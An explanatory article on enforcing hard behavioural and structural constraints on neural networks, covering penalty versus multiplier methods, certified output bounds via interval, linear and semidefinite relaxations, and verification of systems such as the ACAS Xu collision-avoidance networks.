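# Enforcing hard behavioural constraints on neural networks with guaranteed feasibility

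## What a hard constraint on a neural network is

A hard constraint on a neural network is a condition the network must satisfy to count as a solution, however well it performs otherwise. For example, a controller may have to keep a vehicle inside a safe region, or a model may have to fit into a phone's memory. Ordinary training does not ensure that such conditions are met, because it adjusts the network to do well on average over a set of examples, and a network can do well on average while still violating a constraint in some cases. Researchers have developed several kinds of methods for enforcing hard constraints, many of which split training into smaller problems and solve them in turn. The guarantee a method provides depends on the kind of constraint it handles and on how "guaranteed" is defined.

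### The training problem with a constraint added

A neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers x and returns another list, or a single number f(x), by passing x through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds an offset to each resulting number, and applies a simple fixed function. The usual choice of fixed function, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with two such layers computes

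x₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x₂ = ReLU(W₂x₁ + b₂), f(x) = W₃x₂ + b₃.

The network's weights are the entries of the matrices W and the offsets b, written together as θ. Training the network means choosing θ to make a loss function F(θ) small, where F measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the slope of F with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces F.

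With a constraint, the problem becomes minimising F(θ) subject to c(θ) ≤ 0. Here c(θ) measures how much the network violates the requirement, and the network complies when c(θ) is zero or less. Each requirement has its own function c. Weights that satisfy every constraint are feasible, and the solution is the feasible choice of weights with the lowest loss.

### Hard constraints and soft penalties

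Most practitioners instead pick a fixed number w and minimise F(θ) + w·c(θ), which is easier because it is an ordinary training problem with one extra term in the loss. This makes the requirement soft, since a large enough gain in performance can outweigh a violation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their examples is a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. With a penalty, the trained model may still produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade-off nobody specified. Lowering w relaxes the requirement less visibly than raising a stated limit would, because it looks like routine tuning.

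For some problems, no value of w gives the best feasible solution. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57), subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. As x grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best feasible point is where the sine reaches its limit, at x ≈ 0.52, where the cosine is about 0.87. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + w·sin x. For any w below 1, the minimum is at x ≈ 1.57, where the sine is 1, twice what the constraint allows. For any w above 1, it is at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but has a cosine of 1, the highest in the range. At w = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no value of w gives x ≈ 0.52. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the penalty also misses the best feasible point for every other limit on the sine strictly between 0 and 1.

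A one-variable example shows that a penalty can miss the answer at every setting, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real networks. The effort of tuning is easier to observe. In a replication of an earlier experiment, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven complete training runs with different penalty weights to get the share of network weights at zero within one percentage point of 50%.

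Penalties are suitable for soft constraints. Lavado, Soares and Micheletti (2023), in *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks*, define a hard constraint as a strict condition for the model to be valid, and give L₁ regularisation (an extra loss term equal to the total absolute size of the weights) as a typical soft one. The term is meant to guide training in a good direction, not to bring that total to zero, and a hard limit would impose a threshold that isn't part of the problem.

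### Constraints on the weights and constraints on behaviour

Consider two requirements:

- At most 10% of the network's weights are nonzero.
- The output is at most 0 for every input within distance 1 of the origin.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights is a structural constraint, which means a condition on the weights themselves. To check that a network with 20,000 weights has at most 2,000 nonzero ones, a program only has to count them, without using any data or running the network. All the constraints that Lavado and colleagues study are structural. They include limits on the size of the weights, non-negative weights, and weight matrices with orthogonal columns.

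Limiting a network's output over a ball of inputs is a behavioural constraint. A specification states such a constraint precisely, by giving a set of inputs and the outputs allowed on that set. This example comes from *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024), where SDP stands for semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation. The data are points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in up to 40 dimensions. A negative output assigns a point to the inner sphere and a positive output to the outer one, so a network that meets the specification never assigns an inner point to the outer sphere. In the notation above, c(θ) is the largest value of f(x) in the ball.

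The behavioural constraint is hard to check because that largest value is hard to compute. The weights determine it completely, but it can't be read directly from them. Each ReLU unit is either on (its input is positive) or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. But the number of conceivable patterns doubles with every unit. The largest network that Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained has 240 hidden units, so it has up to 2²⁴⁰ patterns, or roughly 10⁷². Many of these never occur for any input, and algorithms can skip many more, but finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very rapid growth in computing time in the worst case. Soletskyi and Dalrymple treat the exact maximum as infeasible to compute beyond a certain network size.

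Testing on many inputs does not settle the matter either. Take the one-input network

f(x) = −0.1 + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.400) − 2000·ReLU(x − 0.401) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.402)

and the requirement that f(x) ≤ 0 for every x from −1 to 1. At each of the 201 points −1.00, −0.99, and so on up to 1.00, the output is exactly −0.1. At x = 0.401 it is 0.9. The violation occupies a stretch of length 0.0018, so a test point drawn at random has a chance of about one in a thousand of landing on it, and in 40 dimensions a violating region can be far smaller in proportion. Trained networks do have such spots. Citing earlier work on the same spheres, Soletskyi and Dalrymple note that classifiers trained in the normal way to a perfect score still give positive outputs at numerous points of the ball, which a search that climbs the slope of the output can find. To rule violations out, one needs a certified bound, that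 is, a proved upper limit on the output over the entire set of inputs.

A structural constraint does not guarantee a behavioural one either. A network whose weights are all zero except the last offset, b₃ = 1, is about as sparse as possible, but it outputs 1 for every input in the ball.

### Projection, multipliers and convexity in small numbers

A projection replaces a point with the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. If no coordinate may be negative, the projection of (3, −2) is (3, 0). *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) gives an equally simple rule for limits on the number of nonzero entries, in which the projection keeps the entries largest in absolute value and sets the others to zero. With two nonzero entries allowed, (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, −1.2) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). If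 each entry must be 0 or 1, the projection rounds it to the nearer value. Behavioural constraints on a general network have no such simple rule. Finding the nearest weights that keep the output at or below 0 over a ball of inputs would require a way to tell which weights do so, and that is hard to compute.

A multiplier is a weight on a constraint that the algorithm adjusts, raising it while the constraint is violated. For example, to minimise the loss (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, the algorithm can minimise (x − 3)² + λ(x − 1), where λ is the multiplier. At λ = 0 the solution is x = 3, which exceeds the limit by 2. At λ = 2 it is x = 2, and at λ = 4 it is x = 1, which meets the limit. Boyd and colleagues interpret multipliers as prices. Here the final multiplier of 4 is roughly how much the loss falls per unit of slack, since loosening the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss from 4 to 3.61.

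This example behaves well because it is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, so it is shaped like a bowl. The function 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² is not convex. Its stationary points, where the slope is zero, are x = −1, x = 0 and x = 2, with values −5, 0 and −32. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it has no direction to move in at these points. If it starts at x = −2 and takes small steps, it will settle at x = −1 and miss the lower value at x = 2. The loss of a neural network is non-convex in its weights, so training is generally not guaranteed to reach the best point.

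Feasible sets can be non-convex too. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. The set of two-dimensional vectors with at most one nonzero entry is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5). A behavioural constraint can likewise make the set of allowed weights non-convex. Suppose the network f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x) must satisfy f(x) ≤ 0 for x from −1 to 1. The weights w = 1, v = −1 comply because the output is never positive, and w = 0, v = 3 comply because the output is always 0. Their average, w = 0.5, v = 1, violates the constraint because it outputs 0.5 at x = 1. Many classical theorems about constrained optimisation assume convexity, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that on non-convex problems constrained solvers lose their global convergence guarantees and may oscillate or diverge.

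### Two meanings of "guaranteed feasibility"

The phrase can describe a method or a network, and writers do not always make clear which they have in mind.

A method guarantees feasibility if anyone who runs it is sure to end up with a feasible network. Ramirez and colleagues point out that when projection takes little compute, or when the output layer can produce only allowed values, training that starts from a feasible point stays feasible at every step. Other theorems are weaker than they seem. For convex problems, Boyd and colleagues prove that the violation left by their algorithm shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows without limit. Any real run stops after finitely many steps, so some violation, called the residual, may remain.

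As a claim about a network, a hard constraint means that somebody has proved that the network, with its weights fixed, meets the specification, regardless of how the weights were found. Soletskyi and Dalrymple offer this sort of guarantee. Their training procedure does not ensure success, and they report that settings such as the learning rate mattered a great deal. The bound that the procedure tracks during training is also typically imprecise, so they recompute it with a separate solver after training. If the recomputed bound is at most 0, the network provably meets the specification.

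When deciding whether to deploy a network, a proof about the network matters more than a proof about its training method. A training method that sometimes fails wastes computing time, which is tolerable if every failure is recognisable. However, a missing proof about the network is not evidence of a violation, because the proof can fail even when the network complies. Soletskyi and Dalrymple observed classifiers that were both perfect and safe but had such large weights that verifiers relying on approximate bounds could not confirm it.

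Some published results on hard constraints offer neither guarantee. Lavado and colleagues report the violation at the end of training as a fraction of the violation at the start. A small fraction shows progress, but the constraint is still violated. If the constraint is that weights must not be negative, this is easy to fix by setting the negative weights to zero and measuring the accuracy again. Behavioural constraints usually have no comparable quick fix.

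Feasibility alone is also easy to achieve, so a claim of guaranteed feasibility needs an accuracy figure with it. A network whose weights are all zero except the last offset, which is −1, outputs −1 for every input. It satisfies "at most 0 on the ball", with a one-line proof, and it also satisfies the 10% limit on nonzero weights. On the two spheres, where half of the points belong to each class, it classifies every inner point correctly and every outer point incorrectly, so its accuracy is 50%. Soletskyi and Dalrymple's achievement was to train networks on this data that are proved feasible and reach between 91% and 97%. A specification can also be so demanding that little besides a constant network satisfies it. Soletskyi and Dalrymple explain that this is why they could not give the outer sphere a matching guarantee. Their bound for a sphere also covers everything inside it, so requiring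 outputs of at least 0 on the outer sphere would require the same on the inner one, where outputs must be at most 0, and the classifier would have to output zero everywhere.

### Splitting the problem into parts

Achieving low loss and satisfying a constraint are often manageable separately but difficult together. Gradient descent is good at lowering a loss, and a projection, where one exists, restores a constraint in a single step. Decomposition exploits this by breaking a problem into easier subproblems. Alternating optimisation solves these in turn, holding the other variables fixed each time, while multipliers bring the partial answers into agreement. Boyd and colleagues trace decomposition with multipliers back to at least the early 1960s. The early algorithms needed strong assumptions to converge. In 1969, Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell each proposed a more robust version, the method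 of multipliers. It minimises the augmented Lagrangian, which is the sum of the loss, a multiplier term for each constraint, and a quadratic penalty on the violation. Bertsekas (1976), in *On Penalty and Multiplier Methods for Constrained Minimization*, obtained global convergence results for non-convex problems, where earlier results had been local. But the quadratic penalty ties together variables that the older algorithms could handle separately. In the mid-1970s, Glowinski and Marrocco, and Gabay and Mercier, solved this by updating the blocks of variables one after another. Their algorithm is called the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM.

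## Choosing which inputs the requirement covers and how to bound them

Before training starts, someone has to decide which inputs the requirement covers. A structural constraint covers none, since it concerns only the weights. A behavioural constraint may cover a finite list of inputs, an average over a distribution, every input in a region, or every trajectory (the sequence of states a system passes through while the network controls it). The table lists these scopes from easiest to hardest.

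| Scope | What a guarantee amounts to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights only | A program inspects the weights and finds that they meet the condition | Everything the network outputs |
| A finite list of inputs | The network gives an allowed output on each entry | All other inputs, however close to an entry |
| An average over a distribution | The average stays within the limit, or close to it, with high probability over the choice of samples | Which inputs break the limit, and by how much |
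| Every input in a region | A proof that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output | Inputs outside the region, and the effect of one output on later inputs |
| Every trajectory of a controlled system | A proof that no path from an allowed start reaches an unsafe state | Whether the real system behaves like its mathematical model |

### Lists and averages

A program can check a finite list of inputs by running the network once on each. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such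 tests cannot prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

A finite list of inputs can cover a whole region if the system rounds its inputs to a fixed grid before the network sees them. The region then contains finitely many distinct cases, and running the network on each one proves the requirement for the whole region if every output meets it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that this works for any size of network and any type of layer. The obstacle is the number of cases, since five inputs with 100 grid values each give ten billion, and 40 inputs with two values each give about a trillion. The proof also holds only if the system keeps the rounding step when it is in use.

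A network can satisfy a constraint on average while violating it on some inputs. Suppose it is 0.1 below its limit on 99 inputs out of 100 and 9 above it on the last one. It is then 0.009 below the limit on average, so it satisfies the averaged constraint. The problem gets worse with several requirements. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, observe that different parts of the input space may violate different requirements, so that the network meets each requirement on average although no part of the space satisfies all of them.

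Boero and colleagues therefore require the constraint to hold with probability one over the distribution. But training uses only samples from the distribution, so they aim for a weaker guarantee with two tolerances, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the trained network satisfies the constraint on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the distribution, and its average loss is within ε of the constrained optimum. Even this guarantee isn't always achievable. They give an example in which no fixed number of samples is enough for all distributions, even though sample averages approach the true averages at a known rate for every network in the class.

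If a network with fixed weights violated the requirement on 0.1% of inputs, the chance that it would satisfy the requirement on all of 3,000 independent test inputs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing all 3,000 tests is therefore good evidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%, but not that it is zero. This evidence applies only to the distribution the test inputs were drawn from, and an attacker or a new environment will supply different inputs.

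### Every input in a region

The requirement that f(x) ≤ B for every x in a region X is the same as

max f(x) ≤ B, where the maximum runs over all x in X.

This turns infinitely many constraints into one. But evaluating that constraint requires finding this maximum, which is NP-hard, and a training method has to do so again every time the weights change.

Many practical specifications fit this form. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, write them as implications: for every x, if Q(x) holds then R(f(x)) must hold, where Q describes the inputs and R the allowed outputs. ACAS Xu shows what Q and R look like in practice. Each of its networks takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score wins. The first of the ten properties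 that Katz and colleagues wrote down concerns a distant, slow intruder:

- Q: the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km), the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.
- R: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

Here X is the set of inputs that satisfy Q, f is one of the five scores, and B is 1,500. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verifier (a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification). Reluplex proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

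Another property is that the network must advise "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. This compares scores, but it reduces to four constraints on maxima, which have the same form as before. The "strong right" score minus each of the other four scores must never exceed zero. The last layer is linear, so each difference is also the output of a network of the same kind.

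### Every trajectory

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, but none of the ten properties rules them out, because each covers only a single run of the network. In flight the network runs once a second, and each advisory changes the inputs to the next run.

Bak and Tran examined the whole loop. In their specification, a path starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and is unsafe if it reaches a state with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. They divided the unsafe states into small cells and worked backwards from each cell, one second at a time, to check whether any allowed start leads there. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They first analysed a version that rounds the state to a grid, and where that version failed,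 they refined the grid until they found collisions in the original system as well. These collisions occurred even though Katz and colleagues had proved, for all 42 networks they tested, that the output is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

Other verifiers work forwards, computing the set of states the system could be in after each step. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, the approximation errors compound, which limits these verifiers to a finite time horizon.

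An unlimited horizon needs a different argument. For example, a vehicle on a line might have to stay between −1 and 1 while a network f moves it from position p to p + f(p) each second. If p + f(p) lies between −1 and 1 for every p in that range, a vehicle that starts inside the range is still inside after one second, and therefore after every later second. To prove that the vehicle never leaves, it is enough to check this one-step condition for every input between −1 and 1.

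Barrier functions generalise this idea. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, with h ≥ 0 at all starting states and h < 0 at all unsafe ones. For continuous-time systems, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) also requires that h not decrease along the system's motion at any state where h = 0, so no trajectory can cross that boundary. The condition covers every state on the boundary, so checking it again requires a bound over a whole set. This set is often large, and Soletskyi and Dalrymple argue that existing verifiers struggle with large sets because their developers have concentrated on small perturbations around individual data points.

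This method still requires finding h, and the proof is only as reliable as the equations of motion. *Vancomycert* describes work by Teuber and colleagues, who start from a set of control actions that a theorem prover has shown to be safe and derive from it a specification for a single run of the network. Any network that meets the specification is guaranteed to be safe for unlimited time.

### Requirements without a written form

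All of this requires formulas for the inputs and the allowed outputs. These are fairly easy to write for a controller whose inputs are distances and speeds. Even complicated requirements about the order and timing of events can be stated precisely. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually", to state that a robot must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at some point.

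Defining the covered inputs formally is very hard for camera images, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a pedestrian. For a rule that a language model must give no unsafe responses, both the inputs and the outputs lack a formula. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the fact that networks learn from examples, often without a high-level statement of requirements.

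The most common partial substitute is to take labelled images and require the label to stay the same under small changes to the pixels. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave such properties out of their method because, they argue, true robustness would have to account for the actual distribution of inputs, which is usually inaccessible. Some requirements need no description of the inputs because they restrict only the outputs. For example, "whatever is labelled a dog must also be labelled an animal" applies to every possible image. Gopinath and colleagues instead extract candidate specifications from a trained network. Their tool looks for patterns of active and inactive units in an inner layer that go with a particular output, and a verifier then tries to prove that the pattern always leads to that output. The resulting specification describes what the network already does, so a person still has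 to judge whether it is what they wanted.

### Replacing the maximum with a certified bound

When a specification does exist, the standard way around the hard maximum is to compute a number U(θ) that is never below it and to constrain that number instead:

max f(x) ≤ U(θ) ≤ B.

The first inequality holds for any weights because of how the program computes U. If training achieves the second, the network meets its specification. The replacement can only make the check too cautious, since a network may still meet its specification when U is above B. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, illustrate this with a network that reads road signs. If the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4, the ranges overlap, and a verifier that has only these ranges must return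 "unknown".

A program computes U by solving a relaxation, an easier version of the problem that also allows some combinations of unit values that no real input could produce. These extra combinations are chosen to make the maximum easy to find. Since all the real combinations are still allowed, U cannot be lower than the true maximum.

A small network shows how three relaxations differ. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x from −1 to 1. This equals |x|, so the true maximum is 1. Suppose the specification is f(x) ≤ 1.5, which the network satisfies.

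### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. If the input ranges to a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, then the ranges for Wx + b have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. The method repeats these two steps for each layer until it reaches the output.

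In the example, x and −x both range from −1 to 1, so the interval for each ReLU is [0, 1] and the interval for their sum is [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove f(x) ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, but they share an input, and one reaches 1 only at x = 1 while the other reaches 1 only at x = −1.

*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that computing interval bounds takes only as much work as running the network twice. A program can tighten the bounds by splitting the input region. For x from 0 to 1, the second ReLU is always 0 and the bound drops to 1. The bound also drops to 1 for x from −1 to 0, so the two halves together prove the specification. With 40 inputs, however, halving every range produces about a trillion pieces.

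The looseness depends on the weights as well as on the function. The network

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

has the same outputs as f between −1 and 1. In its interval calculation the inner sum again ranges from 0 to 2, so the input to the outer ReLU ranges from −1 to 1. The outer ReLU cuts this to between 0 and 1, and the bound on g is 1, which is exact. On the smaller region from −0.5 to 0.5 the bound on g is still 1, although the true maximum is 0.5. Some such failure is unavoidable: Mirman and colleagues proved, in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), that no ReLU network for the absolute value has exact interval bounds on every region. But Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, recall an earlier theorem that some network approximates any given continuous function with interval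 bounds as close to exact as one likes. Training can exploit this freedom. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found the bound quite weak for networks in general but tight for networks that had adapted to it during training.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on its input. Suppose interval propagation has shown that the input v to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation. Otherwise the program replaces the equation z = ReLU(v) with three inequalities:

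z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of z against v, the ReLU is a bent line, and the inequalities allow every point in the triangle between it and the straight line joining its ends. Every constraint is now linear, so maximising the output is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. When the program adds these inequalities, x cancels and the bound is 1. This bound is exact and proves f(x) ≤ 1.5.

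The method gives loose bounds even for a function of two inputs, such as the larger of x and y, which equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the true maximum is 1 and the interval bound is 3. The input to the ReLU ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line is (x − y + 2)/2, and the linear bound on the sum is (x + y)/2 + 1, which reaches 2 at x = y = 1. Baader and colleagues prove that rewriting the network cannot fix this, because no finite ReLU network for the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every region. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman and colleagues, 2019) showed that no convex relaxation that treats one ReLU at a time gives a tighter bound than the triangles do, so the limit applies to all such methods.

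Solving a linear program is much slower than propagating intervals, especially if finding l and u for every unit also requires solving linear programs. Faster variants such as CROWN keep one lower line per unit instead of two and substitute the lines into each other layer by layer, which loosens the bound further.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the observation that z = ReLU(v) holds exactly when

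z(z − v) = 0, z ≥ v and z ≥ 0.

The equation makes z equal to either 0 or v, and the inequalities pick out the larger of the two. For the two units of the example, z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x), the equations become z₁² = xz₁ and z₂² = −xz₂. The relaxation then takes three steps:

1. Put 1, x, z₁ and z₂ in a list and form the 4 × 4 matrix P of all their pairwise products. The constraints, including x² ≤ 1, are linear in the entries of P.
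2. In a true matrix of products every row is a multiple of the first, and this condition is not convex. Replace it with a weaker one, that P is positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any combination of 1, x, z₁ and z₂, multiplied out and evaluated with the entries of P, is never negative.
3. Maximise the entry for z₁ plus the entry for z₂ over all the matrices that remain. This is a convex problem.

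The semidefinite bound for the example can be worked out by hand. Expanding (1 + x − 2z₁)² and using z₁² = xz₁ gives 1 + 2x + x² − 4z₁. A square cannot be negative, so z₁ ≤ (1 + 2x + x²)/4. Similarly, (1 − x − 2z₂)² gives z₂ ≤ (1 − 2x + x²)/4. The sum z₁ + z₂ is therefore at most (1 + x²)/2, which is at most 1, so the semidefinite bound is exact here too. For the larger of x and y, the semidefinite bound is √2, or about 1.41, while the linear bound is 2 and the true maximum is 1.

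The gain comes from the products, which record how units vary together, and it can grow with the size of the problem. For wide networks with random weights and one hidden layer, Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove that linear bounds over a ball grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, while the semidefinite bound levels off. The semidefinite bound requires a matrix with one row for each input and hidden unit, plus one more, and the work in each iteration of their solver grows with the cube of the number of rows. The matrix for their largest network has 281 rows. With 100,000 hidden units, it would have more than 100,000 rows and ten billion entries.

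## Training with multipliers that adapt to violations

With a fixed penalty, the penalty's weight is chosen before training starts. A multiplier method adjusts it during training by alternating between updates to the network's parameters and updates to the multiplier λ, which rises while c(θ) is above zero and falls once c(θ) is below zero. The method uses only the constraint's value and gradient, so c can be the total size of the parameters, the average harmfulness of a chatbot's answers, or the amount by which a certified bound U(θ) exceeds its limit B. The updates are the same in each case, but what they can guarantee about behaviour depends on which of these quantities c is.

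### Gradient descent-ascent

One round has two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·c(θ))

θ ← θ − s·∇(F(θ) + λ·c(θ))

Here ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to the weights, and η and s are step sizes. The algorithm ascends in λ and descends in θ, which gives the method its name. λ usually starts at zero and may not go below it, because a negative λ would make violations lower the loss. If the requirement is an equality, c(θ) = 0, λ may take either sign. Ramirez and colleagues point out that setting η to zero turns the method into a fixed penalty.

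In the earlier example of minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, suppose that λ starts at 0, η is 1, and each round finds the best x exactly, which is x = 3 − λ/2. Then λ runs through 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, while x runs through 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Both approach the right answer (λ = 4, x = 1), but x stays above the limit and still exceeds it by 0.002 after ten updates. Someone who can't accept any violation could train with the limit set to 0.99, in which case x drops below 1 after eight updates. With a step size of η = 5, the method never converges, because λ alternates between 0 and 10 and x alternates between 3 and −2.

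When training a real network, the algorithm takes one gradient step per round instead of finding the best weights, and it often estimates c(θ) from a small random batch of examples. Ramirez and colleagues note that these noisy estimates make the multiplier fluctuate rather than settle.

### The augmented Lagrangian and its penalty schedule

For an equality constraint, the augmented Lagrangian is

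L(θ, λ) = F(θ) + λ·c(θ) + (ρ/2)·c(θ)²

where ρ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. The method of multipliers minimises L over θ, updates λ ← λ + ρ·c(θ), and repeats. In the example, the best feasible point lies on the limit, so the constraint can be x = 1. With ρ = 2, the first three values of x are 2, 1.5 and 1.25. With ρ = 18, they are 1.2, 1.02 and 1.002.

Both terms are necessary. If λ stayed at zero, leaving only the quadratic penalty, x would stop at 1.2 for ρ = 18. In general, x would exceed the limit by 4/(2 + ρ), which is positive however large ρ is. The multiplier removes this remaining violation.

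A larger ρ means fewer updates of λ, but it also makes each minimisation harder. The loss surface becomes very steep in directions that change c and stays shallow in the others, so gradient descent has to take tiny steps. Lavado and colleagues therefore use a schedule, taken from earlier work on physical constraints, that starts with a small ρ and raises it only when progress stalls:

1. Go through the training data once, using gradient descent on L.
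2. Measure the violation. If its squared size has fallen to a set fraction of the best value so far, update the multipliers and leave ρ alone.
3. Otherwise leave the multipliers alone and multiply ρ by a fixed factor, up to a maximum.

The procedure stops early if the loss and the violation are both below chosen tolerances. Otherwise, it runs for the maximum number of rounds and returns the resulting network, whether or not that network is feasible.

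### Reaching a solution that fixed weights miss

In the earlier problem of minimising cos x on [0, π/2] subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, no fixed weight yields the solution, x ≈ 0.524, where the objective is 0.866.

Multipliers can at least give a lower bound on the objective. If λ is not negative and x is feasible, then λ(sin x − 0.5) is zero or less, so

cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) ≤ cos x.

The lowest value of the left side over the interval therefore can't exceed the constrained optimum. The left side is concave (its graph bulges upwards), so its lowest value is at one of the ends. It equals 1 − 0.5λ at x = 0 and 0.5λ at x = π/2. The smaller of these is largest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5. The best bound multipliers can give is 0.5, while the true optimum is 0.866. The difference, 0.366, is the duality gap.

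The value 0.5 can be reached on average by choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability. The sine and cosine then both average 0.5, so the limit holds on average, with a much better objective than 0.866. But half of the time the sine is 1, twice the limit.

Plain gradient descent-ascent fails on this problem. The correct multiplier at the solution is 0.577, which makes the slope of cos x + λ sin x zero at x ≈ 0.524. However, this point is a local maximum, so gradient descent moves away from it. Ramirez and colleagues report that x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an end of the interval, depending on the limit.

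The quadratic penalty turns the local maximum at x ≈ 0.524 into a local minimum once ρ exceeds 1.54, because the second derivative of the augmented Lagrangian there is −1.155 + 0.75ρ. Once ρ exceeds about 4.62, this point is the lowest on the whole interval, so the minimum of the augmented Lagrangian is 0.866 and the gap is closed.

There is a second way to get the same effect. The slope of the augmented Lagrangian is

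∇F(θ) + (λ + ρ·c(θ))·∇c(θ),

so the constraint's effective weight has one part built up from past violations and another proportional to the present one. A proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard device in engineering, sets a multiplier from the same two parts, and an earlier proof by Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien shows that the two methods are equivalent. If x slides past the limit, the weight rises at once instead of several steps later, which damps the oscillation.

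Ramirez and colleagues ran 1,000 of these damped updates from x = 0.5 and λ = 0. At every limit they tried, x ended at the constrained solution and λ at its correct value. However, the theorem behind this guarantees convergence only with enough damping and from a starting point close enough to the solution, and in a large network nobody knows where such a point is.

### Tuning a step size instead of a penalty

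A multiplier method still has settings to choose, so Ramirez and colleagues compared how sensitive the two approaches are to their settings. Their data are 400 points in a plane, split evenly between two classes that a linear classifier can separate almost perfectly. The constraint requires the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. Only half of the points belong to that class, so meeting the constraint lowers accuracy.

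They tried 20 values between 0 and 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes η for the multiplier:

- As penalty weights, the 14 smallest left the average probability between 50% and 54%. The next one, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. The five largest gave 89% or more, with an accuracy of about 50%.
- As step sizes, 15 of the 20 gave 70% after rounding, with an accuracy of 84%. With the five smallest (one of them zero) the multiplier grew too slowly to get there in 10,000 steps.

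In the successful runs the multiplier settled at about 1.83, between 1 and 2.15, two of the penalty weights on the list. The paper acknowledges that a finer search in that range might find a penalty that works. It also uses a loose criterion for success, counting a run as on target if it comes within one percentage point of 70%. Five of the 15 runs ended slightly below 70%, the lowest at 69.93%, and would fail if 70% were a hard constraint.

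The evidence on sparsity is weaker. Ramirez and colleagues write that too strong a penalty hurts performance by removing too many weights. But in their results, training accuracy is 99.97% with 25.3% of the weights active and 99.99% with 50.5% active. The penalty method does require extra training runs here, but the loss of accuracy is negligible.

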